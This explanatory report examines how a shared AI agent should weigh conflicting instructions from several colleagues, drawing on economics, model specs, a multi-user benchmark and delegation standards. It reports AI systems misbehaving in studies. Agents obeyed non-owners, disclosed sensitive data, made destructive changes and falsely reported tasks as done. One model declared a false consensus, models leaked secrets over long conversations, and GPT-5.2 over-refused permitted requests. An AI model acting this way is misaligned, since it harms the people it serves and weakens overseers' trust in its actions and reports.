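The formula is hard to fit to a company. In their test of conflicting instructions, Yang and colleagues give every user one authority level, from 1 to 10. But Sam outranks Priya on releases and Priya outranks Sam on the product calendar, so a single level can't describe either person's authority. Yang and colleagues' test of access to confidential data comes closer to a matrix organisation, because it has a separate list of authorised people for each resource. *Harness-MU* treats each user's profile as immutable, which would have failed when the reorganisation moved release approval to Sam. Yang and colleagues say that their hierarchy is a setting for the benchmark rather than a recommendation, and that real authority levels should come from an explicit policy that people can audit. They leave the weighing of people's differing preferences to future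 work.

### What economists knew about shared agents

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) presents an economic model of one agent whose action affects several principals, who typically want different things. One of its examples is a brand manager in a matrix organisation who answers to both the marketing and the financial vice-president. The principals cannot see what the agent does. Each separately offers the agent a reward that depends on the outcome, and the agent responds to the total on offer.

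The principals get whatever action they end up with at the lowest total cost, but it may be the wrong action. Bernheim and Whinston show that, under fairly natural conditions, an agent that chooses how hard to work will work less hard than the principals would want if they acted together. With *J* principals, each one weighs only 1/*J* of the joint gain from extra effort against the full extra cost. Suppose better release testing would bring Priya, Sam and Ana 90 between them and cost 50 in additional rewards. Each weighs a gain of 30 against a cost of 50 and does not pay, although together they would be 40 better off.

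It isn't clear how much of this applies to software. In the model, principals who act separately do just as well as those who cooperate if the agent doesn't care which action it takes. An AI agent that needs no pay and has no stake in the release may come close to that. But Bernheim and Whinston's principals have to pay to pull the agent away from another principal's preferred action, whereas Priya can instruct the release agent for almost nothing, even when her instruction seriously harms Sam's interests. Free-riding may also shift to maintaining the agent, since all three managers gain if someone keeps its instructions and test criteria up to date, but each would prefer one of the others to do it.

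Bernheim and Whinston suggest two remedies. A "principals' principal" can reward the principals according to results while staying out of their dealings with the agent. Alternatively, the principals can send all their instructions through an intermediary, who is the only one to deal with the agent. In the software company, the chief executive could judge Priya, Sam and Ana on the same release results, or a release manager could collect their requests and alone instruct the agent. The second arrangement fails if Priya can message the agent directly.

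### Why people may misstate what they want

An AI system usually has to find out what people want before it can help them. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a robot acts for a human. The robot does not know at first what the human values and learns by watching. With one human, the human and the robot have the same goal, so the human has good reason to teach the robot honestly.

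*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to *N* humans with different goals. The robot maximises a social welfare function, which is a rule for combining everyone's payoffs into one number. The choice of rule matters as much as the weights did. If the agent adds up Priya's and Sam's values, shipping scores 10 and delay scores 8. If it judges each option by the person who does worst from it, delay scores 2 and shipping scores 0.

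People also gain a reason to misstate their preferences. In an example where Priya and Sam each have a weight of 0.5 and score the options from 0 to 10, shipping wins by 5 to 4 if both answer honestly. If Sam scores delay at 10 instead of 6, delay wins by 6 to 5. Priya can respond by scoring delay at 0, which produces a tie at 5. Both are then using the ends of the scale, so their scores no longer show how much either of them cares, and any change in the weights would break the tie.

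Fickinger and colleagues use a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 to examine whether a better method could make honesty the best strategy. A method is "straightforward" if everyone has a best strategy whatever the others do. When people care mainly about what the robot will do later, and the method leaves nothing to chance, it can be straightforward only if it limits the possible outcomes to two or lets one person choose. A yes-or-no vote on shipping can therefore be safe from manipulation. With a third option, such as releasing to 5% of customers first, somebody may again gain by misstating a preference, unless one person decides.

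This is a reason to have something like Fayol's single superior, at least within each decision. If Sam alone chooses among the release options, Sam gains nothing by exaggerating to the agent. Priya's wishes then count only as far as Sam considers them, and Priya may still exaggerate to Sam.

Fickinger and colleagues tested the manipulation in a simulation where two "humans" showed a robot how to move around a small grid. Honesty worked better with one pair of preferences, but with another, one of the humans did better by demonstrating a route it would not have chosen for itself. In a follow-up under the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can work out such a misleading demonstration quickly. They compare this to the manipulation of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had it making racist remarks, partly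 by feeding it extreme inputs. Neither paper studied employees. Colleagues who work together for years have reputations to protect, so Sam may well exaggerate less than the theory predicts.

The follow-up also offers a partial solution, which is to make the demonstration matter to the person giving it. In an example with three voters and three options, Fickinger, Critch and their co-authors show that the share of possible preferences that leave room for manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when voters care as much about the direct consequences of their own vote as about the result. A company could apply this by limiting each manager to a few urgent requests per quarter. If Priya uses one on a minor feature in January, that leaves one fewer for the big launch in March.

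### The organisation as the single principal

A sceptic might object that the agent has only one principal, the company, because the agent works for the company and Priya, Sam and Ana are its employees. This is partly right, since the company pays for the agent and has an interest in the release that is neither Priya's nor Sam's. Bernheim and Whinston accept the same simplification for shareholders and managers. Shareholders may disagree about the firm's aims, but a procedure guarantees that they reach a collective decision on managers' pay, so an economist can treat them as a single principal.

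*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) raises the same question. It sorts cases of delegation by the number of humans and then the number of AI systems, as single/single, single/multi, multi/single or multi/multi. An institution counts as a single human if it is organised and internally aligned enough for an AI system to model it as one, but the paper leaves open when that is true. The release agent is a multi/single case if its three managers count separately and a single/single case if the company counts as one. If the agent hands testing to a second agent, these become multi/multi and single/multi.

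Critch and Krueger write about AI systems powerful enough to threaten human survival, but they expect single-human cases to become multi-human ones in ways that would be familiar in most offices. Once a system becomes important, outsiders want a share of control, and its creators find that they disagree about how to use it. Priya's team might have set up a release agent for itself, and Ana might then have taken an interest when the hosting bill rose.

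So the sceptic's answer depends on the company having a procedure the agent can use. Shareholders vote on a few matters, perhaps once a year, but the release agent gets instructions every day and has to determine each time whether an instruction is the company's or just Priya's. Telling it to do what is best for the company does not help, because Priya and Sam both believe they are asking for that. Yang and colleagues expect models without a rule for such conflicts to favour instructions that are worded assertively or come from roles that appear often. The agent would then treat the most forceful manager's instruction as the company's.

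A rule for who decides on the company's behalf on each matter removes most of the difficulty. If the agent follows the three managers' existing division of authority, it treats Priya's "ship now" as a request and Sam's "wait" as the company's decision. The agent then needs no weights, and the single-principal formula applies again to each matter separately.

A rule that gives each person authority over different matters stops working where those matters overlap. Suppose Sam requires an extra security scan that would push the hosting bill over Ana's limit. Both are acting within their authority, so the rule must either rank them or name someone to choose between them. Even a single spokesperson does not always help. Critch and Krueger point out that when a committee sends one delegate to instruct an AI system, the system may still have to model the committee, including its members' relative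 authority, to interpret the delegate's instructions. For example, if the chief executive tells the agent to release "when everyone is happy", the agent has to determine whether "everyone" includes Ana.

Even when there is one decision-maker, some people may not be entitled to see everything. Sam may have told the agent about a flaw that Priya's team should not hear about yet. If the agent took the company to be its only principal in every respect, it could assume that any manager may read what another has told it.

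A workable rule for the release agent might take five lines of its instructions: one for each manager's decisions, one requiring the agent to refer overlaps to the chief executive and wait, and one on what it must keep private. The rule would also need a date and the name of the person who may change it, because the last reorganisation made one version wrong.

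## How assistants rank conflicting instructions from colleagues

Suppose Priya tells the release agent to ship, Sam tells it to wait, and nobody has yet specified in its instructions which of them decides. The agent's next action depends on the rules the model's developer has set for conflicting instructions and on how well the model has learned to follow them.

### The developers' written rules

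Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses the text in training. Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. The document uses the term "principal hierarchy" for the trust and weight each should get.

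A person's role in the conversation determines what kind of principal they are. Sam is an operator when writing the agent's standing instructions, but becomes a user, with less trust, when messaging the agent an hour later about a particular release. Operators can grant users more trust, up to their own level. A user who claims a higher position without proof still gets only a user's trust.

The constitution also allows for users with different authority. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritise users, for example by having one direct a project's design and another control its resources. Priya, Sam and Ana have a similar division of authority, but Claude will trust Priya and Sam equally until the operator tells it about that division.

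Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and accept that judgement is less predictable. They see a stronger case for rules where mistakes are so serious that people need to know in advance what the model will do. A right of approval seems to be such a case, because Sam has to be able to rely on the agent to wait, however good Priya's reasons for shipping are.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit ranks. Its October 2025 edition sets out a "chain of command" that ranks both the document's own rules and the messages a model receives (OpenAI, 2025).

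| Level | Where the instructions come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | A ban on helping to create cyberweapons |
| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or group of users | Different rules for younger users |
| Developer | The business that builds on the model | "No releases on Fridays" |
| User | The people who use the result | Priya's request for a Thursday slot |
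| Guideline | Defaults that context can override | Avoiding swear words |
| No authority | Tool results and quoted text | The word "approved" in a test log |

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes an updated chain of command. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the previous one and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

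Some smaller changes do affect a shared agent. The rule on controlling side effects has moved from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, although it may add little to what users could already do. When an agent has several users, it is unclear which of them may waive a precaution. Priya might tell the agent to skip a backup that Sam was relying on. Another addition helps Sam because it tells the model not to get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step, so an agent that has to hold a release should not ask a second agent to deploy it.

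The new edition also has a section on memory and context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, highlights one of the section's rules, that a preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same level or above. After months of taking approvals from Priya, the release agent may have inferred that Priya's approval is enough. Under this rule, an explicit "wait" from Sam overrides that inference.

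### Two colleagues at the user level

These rankings, like the ranked roles in OpenAI's message format, do not separate Priya from Sam, because both write to the agent as users. The same thing happens in consumer products such as ChatGPT's group chats, where someone can share an invitation link with up to twenty people. Gruber (2025) quotes OpenAI's instructions for these chats.

Under the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, when two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one supersedes the earlier one. This makes sense for one user, because people change their minds and expect the assistant to follow. If the rule is applied literally to two users, the agent obeys whoever spoke last. If Priya writes "ship" at 10:00 and Sam writes "wait" at 10:05, the agent waits, but it ships if Priya writes "ship" again at 10:10.

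Another part of the same edition gives priority to whoever spoke first. Before a long task, the model and the user should share an understanding of the "scope of autonomy", which covers what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. Only the original user or the developer can change that scope. If Sam started the task and ruled out deployment, Priya cannot add it later. If Priya started the task and included deployment, it is less clear whether Sam can tell the model to "wait", because that could be an ordinary instruction or an attempt to change Priya's scope.

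Neither rule depends on who holds release approval. A model might still avoid the worst outcome, because OpenAI also tells it to be cautious when it is unsure what people want, to ask before costly actions and to prefer steps it can easily reverse. The agent can end a delay with one command, but it cannot undo the effects of a faulty release on customers. Caution would therefore usually favour Sam, even when Priya was right and the delay was about to lose the company a contract.

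Stating the division of decisions in the developer's instructions would settle the matter, but only if the model follows them.

### Training a model to follow a ranking

Developers first tackled this problem to defend against attackers. An agent that reads web pages and emails may come across text that tells it to forward someone's files, and early chat models could not reliably tell such text from a user's instruction. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on examples that combined text from higher- and lower-ranked sources. The correct response followed both instructions if they were compatible and ignored the lower-ranked one if they clashed.

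Other methods rely less on the model's own judgement for protection. Yang and colleagues mention StruQ, which separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, and CaMeL, a 2025 system that uses checks outside the model to control what an agent may do and where information may flow. These methods help keep a stranger's text from taking control of the release agent. They help less in a dispute between Priya and Sam, because both are legitimate users and neither's message is untrusted data.

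OpenAI's models have become better at following its published rules, the Model Spec. OpenAI measured overall compliance at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also found that models had improved at respecting the chain of command. But the overall rates cover everything in the Spec, including tone and personality, so a model could score well and still handle a disagreement between two colleagues badly.

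### A benchmark with several users

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, Muses-Bench, to test that situation. It evaluates 26 models on following instructions, guarding confidential information and arranging meetings.

One of the instruction task's two parts, selection, has 304 scenarios with two to ten users each. The model receives an overall objective and each user's requests and authority level, then lists the requests it accepts and those it refuses. In one example, a chief executive wants to stop developing new models, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog.

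The score for selection is an F1 score, which penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals:

F1 = 2 × (valid requests accepted) ÷ (all requests accepted + all valid requests)

If four requests are valid and the model accepts five, including three of the valid ones, its score is 2 × 3 ÷ (5 + 4), or about 0.67. A model that accepted only two requests, both valid, would also score about 0.67, because it would have missed half of the valid requests.

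The execution part has 1,298 scenarios, in which the model has to rank the instructions and carry them out. The scenarios contain requirements that a program can check, such as keeping a report under 100 words, and the score is the share of requirements that the response meets.

In the access task, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and has a list of people who may see it. Some people who aren't on the list try to get it anyway, by applying pressure or falsely claiming authorisation. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people to whom the model reveals nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorised people who get what they asked for. In the meeting task, the model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend. People state their availability at the start in half of the task's 216 scenarios, and the model has to ask for it in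 the other half.

These are six of the 26 sets of results, with all scores out of 100:

| Model | Selection | Execution | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
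| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI whose weights anyone can download, has the highest average. The average counts the five scores equally, so GLM-5.3 leads mainly because it has no very low score. Gemini 3 Pro does better on selection and privacy, which might matter most to a company choosing a model for a release agent.

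The scenarios and the people in them are synthetic. To check that the scenarios were realistic, Yang and colleagues had three people each rate 60 cases, which included a model's response, on scales from 1 to 5. Of the 180 ratings, 80.6% gave the scenario at least 4 for plausibility. A larger share, 94.4%, gave at least 4 on whether the response had broken the stated policy or goal, which supports the way the benchmark identifies failures. All 60 cases came from the access and meeting tasks, so the ratings do not cover the instruction task, which is the closest of the three to a dispute over a release.

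### Whether disagreement causes the errors

The best models are good at selection. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored 96.9. Their task was easier than the release agent's would be, because the scenario gave each user a numerical authority level and the prompt told the model to use it.

GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, largely because it refused too many requests. It accepted only 45.8% of the requests it could have carried out together, and it identified the complete set in 11.2% of scenarios. If Priya and Sam disagreed, a release agent with this fault might also drop Ana's harmless question about the hosting bill.

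A model can choose the right instructions and still fail to carry them out. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, scored 83.8 for selecting instructions but 57.9 for executing them. Models also executed instructions less well when users disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol met 94.2% of the requirements when users' instructions were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. GLM-5.3 fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%.

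Yang and colleagues also ran a control that helps show whether disagreement confuses the models. They removed the other users and gave four older models one person's request at a time. For the scenarios with conflict, they used the requests of the people with the highest authority, which the models should have followed anyway.

| Model | Compatible, all users present | Conflict, all users present | Compatible, one user alone | From a conflict, one user alone |
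|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 73.6 | 87.3 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 77.3 | 86.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 | 49.7 | 61.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 60.2 | 66.9 | 71.2 |

In the two right-hand columns, only one person is speaking, so there is no disagreement. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 21 points lower on requests taken from the conflict scenarios than on the others, and GPT-5.2 scored about 9 points lower. The conflict requests were probably harder for these two models even without a conflict. Removing the other users did raise the two weaker models' scores on these requests, by 5.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B.

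The control therefore supports the obvious conclusion for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B but not for the other two models. Yang and colleagues did not run it on GPT-5.6-Sol, so harder requests may also explain part of that model's fall from 94.2 to 86.8.

### Keeping secrets without refusing everyone

The access task measures how well a model keeps secrets from unauthorised people while sharing them with authorised ones. A model can easily do better at one by doing worse at the other, since telling nobody would protect a secret perfectly. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but 60.4 for utility, so about two in five authorised requests failed. If the release agent failed Sam's security team that often, the team would probably start keeping its test results somewhere more convenient, and perhaps less secure.

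Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful to authorised people, with a utility score of 84.1, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. The trade-off was clearer in its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose privacy score fell from 98.6 to 77.8 between its first and last responses while its utility score rose from 94.7 to 96.7. By the end, it had disclosed something to an unauthorised person in more than a third of the scenarios. A company that tests an agent with a single forbidden question could easily miss this decline in privacy.

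Some leaks occurred even though the model appeared to retain the rule. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised request, then disclosed a confidential session ID while still stating that direct access was prohibited. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model was applying the restriction to how people accessed the information rather than to the information itself.

They also reran the access task with only one person speaking to the model in each conversation. All four models in this control served authorised users better when the others were absent. GPT-5.2's utility score rose from 60.3 to 99.5, but its privacy score fell from 100.0 to 68.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score rose from 78.3 to 89.6. The presence of colleagues had made GPT-5.2 much more cautious and Claude less cautious. If the company tests the release agent with one employee at a time, the results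 may overstate or understate how well it will behave in a shared channel.

The new Model Spec partly addresses this. KIberblick describes an example from it in which a user who once told the model that she was pregnant later asks for help with a message to colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. This is harder than keeping a salary database confidential, because nobody has given the model a list of who may know.

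### Arranging a meeting

Most of the stronger models got their lowest or nearly lowest scores on scheduling, though it sounds like the easiest task. Even GLM-5.3 failed in one case in five. Success rates fell and the number of turns rose as Yang and colleagues increased the group from two people to twenty.

Llama 3 70B tended to declare agreement too early. In one conversation, a participant called Rupert explained that Wednesday at 10:30 was impossible because of critical system maintenance. The model wrote that there was a consensus and that it had found a time that also worked for Rupert, and set the meeting for Wednesday at 10:30.

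In another control, a single organiser spoke for all the participants, using their calendars. The constraints stayed the same, but success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63.0 to 94.4 when all availability was known from the start. Yang and colleagues conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty. Some of the gain may instead have occurred because an organiser reading from calendars does not haggle, change position or reply vaguely.

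The scores in the main test also depended on which model simulated the participants. When Yang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini in that role, the success rates of the three models they retested fell by 3 to 28 points. GLM-5.3's score of 80.1% is therefore useful for comparing it with other models, but it does not predict how often the model would succeed with real colleagues.

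The organiser control strengthens the case for the software company to have only a release manager instruct the agent, since the agent would then have one person to keep track of. The release manager would still have to reconcile Priya's and Sam's requests.

### Stating the policy or filtering the requests

A remedy that needs fewer resources is to tell the model who its users are. Yang and colleagues gave models a "policy manifest", a verified list of users with their roles and authority, together with a procedure for resolving conflicts. This raised Qwen3-30B's execution score by 7.3 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8. The changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were small enough to be due to chance.

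The researchers also tried removing every request except those from the people with the highest authority before the model saw them. They call this an "oracle gate" because it always keeps the right people's requests, which no real filter would. GPT-4o-mini gained 15.3 points, the largest improvement from either remedy. Qwen3-30B lost 5.2, although that could be chance. Filtering can hurt because a request that the model should not follow may still contain information it needs. If Sam writes "approved for the slot Priya asked for" and a filter has removed Priya's message, the model has no record of which slot she requested.

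The five lines of instructions are still useful despite these results, because somebody has to decide who approves releases and a model cannot follow a division of authority it hasn't been given. But the company should not assume that the agent will obey the instructions just because they are in its prompt. The company could test this by sending the agent a few dozen invented disputes before connecting it to the live product. It could repeat the test whenever it changes the model, since the same text helped one model and hurt another.

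Job titles can also interfere with how models rank instructions. In a further test, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and told the model that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it gave some weight to seniority despite the instructions. This could matter if Sam delegates release approval to a junior security engineer, because the agent would then have to refuse the head of product if the engineer withheld approval.

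Muses-Bench does not test how models respond when authority changes. Each person's authority level stays the same throughout a scenario, and Yang and colleagues leave role changes, delegation and the withdrawal of permissions to future research. A model could score 100 on selection and still accept Priya's approval the day after the reorganisation. The benchmark also predates the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.6-Sol and GLM-5.3, do much better than most of the older ones, so current models may well do better still, but uneven progress across tasks makes it hard to guess where.

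### Agents with real tools

In the instruction task, a wrong choice produces a wrong list or a bad report. *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from early 2026, describes an experiment with agents that could use email, chat and file storage and had lasting memory. Twenty people interacted with them over two weeks, and some tried to cause trouble. Each agent was supposed to act on its owner's instructions, but some carried out requests from other people. The paper records disclosures of sensitive information and destructive changes to the systems the agents ran on.

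The paper reports case studies, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often they would happen in an ordinary company. Most employees are also not trying to break the agent, but Priya could cause a failure without trying to. If she asked for a release that is no longer hers to approve, an agent that tends to help whoever is asking might deploy it.

In several of the cases, an agent reported completing a task when the system's state showed it had not. Sam should therefore check the live product after telling the release agent to wait, even if the agent replies that it has stopped the release.

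## Whose permissions a shared agent uses

If the release agent wrongly accepts Priya's approval, it can do damage only if the deployment system gives it access. That system checks a credential, such as a password or digital token, and looks up what the holder may do, regardless of the agent's written instructions. A company that shares one agent among several managers therefore has to decide whose permissions the agent uses.

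### Three designs and their audit logs

Suppose Sam has approved version 4.2, and Priya asks the agent to put it live on Thursday. Priya's own account can deploy any version that Sam has approved.

The quickest design is to let the agent use Priya's access, for example by giving it Priya's password. Engineers call this impersonation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for swapping one credential for another, strictly defines an impersonator as indistinguishable from the person within the rights it has received. The agent's actions therefore appear in the deployment system as Priya's.

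The agent can instead have its own account, with permissions granted by an administrator. Priya's request then reaches the agent as a chat message, and the deployment system never receives Priya's name.

Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity but presents a token that also identifies Priya. The token is a small record, usually signed, that a service can verify. Its "sub" (subject) field holds Priya's name, and its "act" (actor) field holds the agent's.

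| Design | Log entry for the release | Missing from the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed access | Priya deployed version 4.2 | An agent did it |
| Own account | Release agent deployed version 4.2 | Priya asked for it |
| Token with both names | Release agent deployed version 4.2 for Priya | Sam approved it |

If customers lose access to their accounts on Friday and the agent was using Priya's access, the log records the action under Priya's name, even if the agent acted on a misunderstanding while Priya was asleep. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that borrowed access undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they cannot later deny it. If the agent has a separate account, an investigator has to match the time of the deployment to the agent's chat history, which is hard if Priya and Sam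 were both writing to the agent.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and binding it to the person or system that operates the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, also favours a token that carries both identities, because this links them in an auditable way from the start.

To get such a token, the agent sends the company's authorisation server one token that identifies Priya and another that identifies itself. The server checks both. Priya's token may include a "may_act" field that lists who can act for Priya, which the server can use to decide whether to approve the request. If it approves, it issues a new token for the deployment system. This token can grant fewer rights than Priya has and expire quickly, after one minute in the standard's example.

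If the release agent hands work to another agent, the token can record the whole chain. But under the rules set out by Jones and colleagues, services may consider only the subject and the current actor when deciding on access, so earlier agents are recorded but do not affect the decision. Suppliers also record these relationships in different ways. In the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing standards do not define one consistent form for all the common types of token.

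### The confused deputy

A shared agent's own account tends to accumulate access because Ana, Sam and Priya each need the agent to reach different systems. This creates what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks access to a system gets a program that has access to use it for them.

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its home directory to save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it sufficient and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

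The code for saving debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. Engineers added a command that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

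The release agent could make the same mistake without anyone attacking it. Suppose Ana has given the agent's account access to payroll so that it can forecast staff costs. Priya asks what each engineer would cost for a Saturday release, and the agent looks up their salaries and replies. The payroll system logs the lookup as a permitted request from a known account.

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies published joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to the trade news site TechInformed, the guidance describes a person with few permissions manipulating a trusted agent into doing what that person could not do directly. The audit log may look legitimate because the action runs under the agent's identity.

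### Payroll for Ana, deployments for Priya

Suppose Ana may read payroll and the release calendar, while Priya may deploy approved code and read the release calendar. An agent they share could have the union of their permissions (everything either may do), the intersection (only what both may do) or the permissions of whoever is asking.

| Agent's rights | Ana asks about payroll | Priya asks to deploy | Priya asks about payroll |
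|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Works | Works | Exposes salaries |
| Intersection | Fails | Fails | Refused |
| Requester's rights | Works | Works | Refused |

The intersection is safe, but it lets the agent read only the calendar. Using the requester's rights works for both managers, as long as the agent doesn't carry information between them. If it read the salaries for Ana on Monday and kept them in memory, it could reveal them to Priya on Tuesday without opening payroll again. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress that permission to read a document need not include permission to pass it on. A shared agent therefore needs controls that track where information came from and who may receive it.

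Using the requester's rights also fails when a task needs two people's rights. Suppose Priya asks the agent to deploy on Saturday if the engineers' overtime fits Ana's budget. The agent needs Priya's rights to deploy and Ana's to read payroll, so neither person's rights are enough. Giving it both sets for the afternoon would mean going back to a union of users' permissions.

Ana could let the agent answer Priya's question with only a yes or a no. But if Priya chooses the limit each time, she can narrow a €10,000 range to about €10 with ten answers, so Ana should set a single limit herself. Zhou and Zhang add that a one-word answer may carry little information but have large consequences, so the system must check what the person giving it has the right to decide. Ana's "yes" settles the budget question but not whether version 4.2 is secure.

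Avoiding payroll altogether may be better. Zhou and Zhang argue that minimising permissions should begin with the choice of plan, because an agent that starts from an intrusive plan will need intrusive permissions. They propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan that fits within the rights it already has. If finance publishes a standard overtime rate, the agent can multiply it by the number of engineers without seeing anyone's salary.

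### When several agents add up to an approval

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces it to accounting and financial work. The software company uses it for releases by having Priya's team build a version and Sam approve it.

Several agents can together undo this division even if each has limited permissions. Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI governance software, describes one agent that drafts payment instructions, another that checks their format and a third that submits whatever passes. Together they can make payments, although nobody granted that power and each permission looks reasonable in a review.

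The same could happen to Sam's approval. Suppose the company splits the release agent into one agent that packages new versions, one that marks a version "checked" when its test log has no errors, and one that deploys anything marked "checked". If Priya's team can edit what counts as an error, it can get a version deployed without Sam. This would give product back the power to approve releases, which it lost in the reorganisation.

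Adding a reviewing agent may not make a system safer. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes replicating authority from separating it. Both add agents, but only separation increases the number of agents that must act together. For example, if two agents can each deploy alone, either one can cause a bad release.

Kovrr recommends blocking every path by which an agent that proposes an action could hand the work to one that approves it. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, includes a pattern in which the agent that builds a program cannot run it. The approval identifies the exact file by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If Sam approved a digest rather than a version number, any later change to the code would void the approval. The deployment system should check that approval itself, whichever agent makes the request. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026)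 models this as a check at the tool, so an agent can request an action without having the authority to carry it out.

Spending limits can fail in a similar way. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two others, each with a limit of one, and they buy two. If Ana allows €5,000 of extra hosting and the release agent passes that limit to each of two helpers, the bill could rise by €10,000. The helpers need a shared record where each reserves money before spending it. Checking the balance and reserving the money must happen in one step, or both helpers could claim the same €5,000.

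### Delegation that a service can verify

An outside service may not know the company's agents at all. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for it to confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person and that the person has given it the necessary permission. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "sign in with" buttons, and uses three tokens:

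- A user ID token identifies the person.
- An agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- A delegation token, signed by the person, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

Priya would log in, register the agent with the company's identity provider and sign a delegation token allowing it to deploy version 4.2 before Friday. The deployment system would verify the tokens from all three steps before letting the agent in.

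South and colleagues prefer to set the limits with structured rules about resources, which ordinary software can enforce even if someone tricks the model. They don't want to rely on plain English, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. A language model can turn a person's request into structured rules for that person to review. For example, someone might ask to give an agent access to a project's folders but not to the financial ones, and the model would list which folders the agent could and couldn't open.

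The reviewer may miss a mistake, particularly in a long policy. South and colleagues leave testing of the translation step to future work, and they warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many permission requests approve them without looking. NIST similarly says that people asked for approval get used to clicking "allow" to keep the work moving, which weakens the accountability that the approval was supposed to provide.

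A token can also be genuine and still allow too much. Suppose Sam approves version 4.2 for Thursday, but the system issues a token that just permits deployment. The deployment system would correctly validate the token and could then accept version 4.3 on Friday. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a subset:

effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the approved policy allows

Here the controls allow Friday's release and the policy doesn't, so the condition fails although nobody has forged anything.

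The delegation token carries one person's signature and the OAuth token has one subject, so neither can by itself represent that a release needs both Priya's request and Sam's approval. The nested "act" fields don't help, because they list earlier actors rather than people who must agree. The company still needs the separate check of Sam's approval in the deployment system.

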